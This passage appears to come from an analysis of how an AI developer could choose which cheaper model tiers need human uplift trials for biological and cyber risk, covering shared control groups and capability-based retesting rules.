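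A developer can spend less on these comparisons by testing two tiers in one trial. Comparing 75 people using Opus with 75 working without AI takes 150 participants. A separate trial of Sonnet would take another 150, but adding Sonnet to the first trial would take only 75 more because both models can share the control group. Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after Opus 5.5, so a joint trial before release might have been feasible.

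A rule to retest every cheap model that outscores an older flagship would cover most releases as long as all tiers keep improving. The same comparison is more useful for deciding when to extend safeguards, which is roughly how Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 in biology. Human tests are a better use of money when the verdict on the older flagship was uncertain or the cheaper model will reach many more users.

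Selecting models by their measured ability in each risk area is the most promising of these rules. A developer would run the automated tests on every model and add human work when a cheaper model came close to the flagship in a dangerous area, or beat it on an important part of the task. Under this rule, Sonnet 5 probably would not have needed extra cyber tests, but its biological results would have made a human trial worth considering. The rule needs automated tests that still distinguish between strong models, so Anthropic would first have to replace the AI research tests that its models have saturated.
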